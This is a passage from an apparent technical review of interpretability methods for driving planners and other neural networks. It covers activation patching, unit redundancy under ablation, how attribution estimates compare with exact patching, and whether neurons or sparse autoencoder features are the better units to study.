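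A very large change to a unit can produce an effect that the unit never has in normal driving. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the language model repeated the word "school" over and over. A researcher who counted only school-related words would have called that a success. Similarly, a planner's path might bend left only because the change has disrupted the network's output, so the test should also check whether the path stays on the road and the speed is plausible.

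The simplest control is to record each unit's activations over many drives and, when intervening on a unit, keep its value between, for example, the 1st and 99th percentiles of those activations. Policy Dissection used values well outside this range, and Gagvani and colleagues probably did too.

Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying an activation from another run. For a planner, the steps would be:

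1. Run it on a scene with the route command "left" and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same scene with the command "straight".
3. Run it with "straight" again, but give one unit its activation from the first run.
4. Measure how far the path moves towards the left-turn path.

The unit does take the copied value in that scene, though the combination with the other units' values may still be unusual. The same steps work with two images, such as one of a red light and one of a green light. Gagvani and colleagues ran the same images with different commands, as this test requires, but used the runs to divide up the variance in the sparse code, not for patching.

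### Units that take over for each other

Ablating a unit may have no effect because another unit has the same function. Suppose two units each contribute 3 to the input of a tanh unit that starts a left turn. With both present, its activation is tanh(6), almost exactly 1. Removing either one leaves tanh(3), which is 0.995, so each unit looks irrelevant when tested alone, but removing both leaves 0.

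Studies of simple control policies suggest that this kind of redundancy is common, but they removed blocks of units, so they don't show what any single unit does. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (*How Do You Act?*, 2020) trained networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum. They then set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer.

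In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference to performance. Testing those 400 units one at a time would probably have made every one look unnecessary. In the second layer, removing even small blocks sharply reduced performance in both tasks with a cart. Some ablations improved performance, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the higher GTRS score after Motzkus and Bernhard removed three features.

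Meyes and colleagues also correlated each unit's activity with the network's actions. In the two cart tasks, networks whose units correlated only weakly with the actions tended to do best, but in the pendulum task the opposite was true. A strong correlation with steering is therefore not a reliable sign that a network depends on that unit. Failure may itself cause part of the difference between better and worse networks, because a cart that has dropped its pole moves differently, which changes the correlations.

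The wire-loop robot had similar redundancy, in that no single group was essential to any movement. Removing a group also shifted the movement in the same direction whatever the image showed. One would expect this if each group normally adds a steady push that the others balance, because setting the group to zero removes that push. So if removing a group shifts the robot to the right on every image, that does not show that the group handles left turns. Setting the group to its average would have kept the steady push, so any remaining effect would have come from losing the part of the group's activity that depends on the image.

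A researcher can look for backups by removing the candidate together with the units that correlate most strongly with it. Testing every pair among 512 units would take 130,816 ablations, but the eight command neurons in the lane-following controller form only 28 pairs. Wang and colleagues removed those neurons one at a time, so the three that seemed unnecessary could still include two that back each other up.

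Redundancy isn't a fault in a driving network. In the DeepMind experiments that The Register covered, the image classifiers whose performance dropped least when researchers deleted neurons also generalised better to new images.

### Checking quick estimates against exact ones

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit and input. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the slope of the output, as Motzkus and Bernhard's quick estimates in GTRS do. It fails for the tanh unit with an input of 6. The slope there is about 0.00002, so the estimated effect of removing both contributing units is about 0.00015, but the true effect is 1.

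In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) compared estimated and exact patching effects in two models that control robot arms. They altered the written instructions for recorded tasks, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched whole layers rather than single units. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, indistinguishable from zero. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of swapping directions was slightly positive, although the exact effect was strongly negative.

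This affects the GTRS study, because a feature with a large effect but a small estimate would never have reached the exact ablation. The risk is probably modest there, since the features feed straight into the scoring heads and slope estimates tend to get worse further from the output. Ablating all 256 SAE features exactly would check this, and it should take little compute because only the heads have to run again after each ablation.

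Wulff and Cangelosi also report that swapping "left" and "right" in GR00T N1.7 had some of the largest effects on the arm's actions but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. An SAE learns to preserve whatever makes up most of the variation in activations. If a planner also represents left and right with a small difference, its SAE could rebuild the activations almost perfectly and still lose the part that determines which way the car turns. Comparing the planned turns with and without the SAE would reveal this loss.

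### Units or sparse features

All these controls apply to both units and sparse features, but researchers disagree about which to examine. The SAE studies of planners rely on the standard argument for SAEs, from Anthropic (2023), that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand because many neurons are polysemantic.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay disputes this. Besides auditing Qwen3-32B, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four percentage points, but Neel Nanda's objection to the loose definition applies here too. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% for GPT-2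 XL and the 90% for Qwen3-32B are not directly comparable. Nanda also doubts that a neuron's main meaning gives a complete picture, since the neuron may do something else in combination with others.

Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 work at Anthropic on what neurons contribute to the output supports part of Cammarata's case. Arora and colleagues had already used neurons to trace how a language model reaches an answer. But Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues in which sparse features had more specific meanings than neurons.

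Researchers have yet to test whether individual units or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features affect a driving planner's manoeuvres more selectively. A fair comparison would use units inside the planner's transformer blocks and features from an SAE trained on the same activations. The researcher would select from equal numbers of candidate units and features using the same drives, then test the best of each on the same new drives to compare how selectively they affect left turns, stops and lane changes.

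Units would have a practical advantage, because a researcher can alter them without first replacing the planner's activations with an imperfect reconstruction. Sparse features would be better if the planner spreads a manoeuvre over many units, because changing one feature can then change all of those units together.
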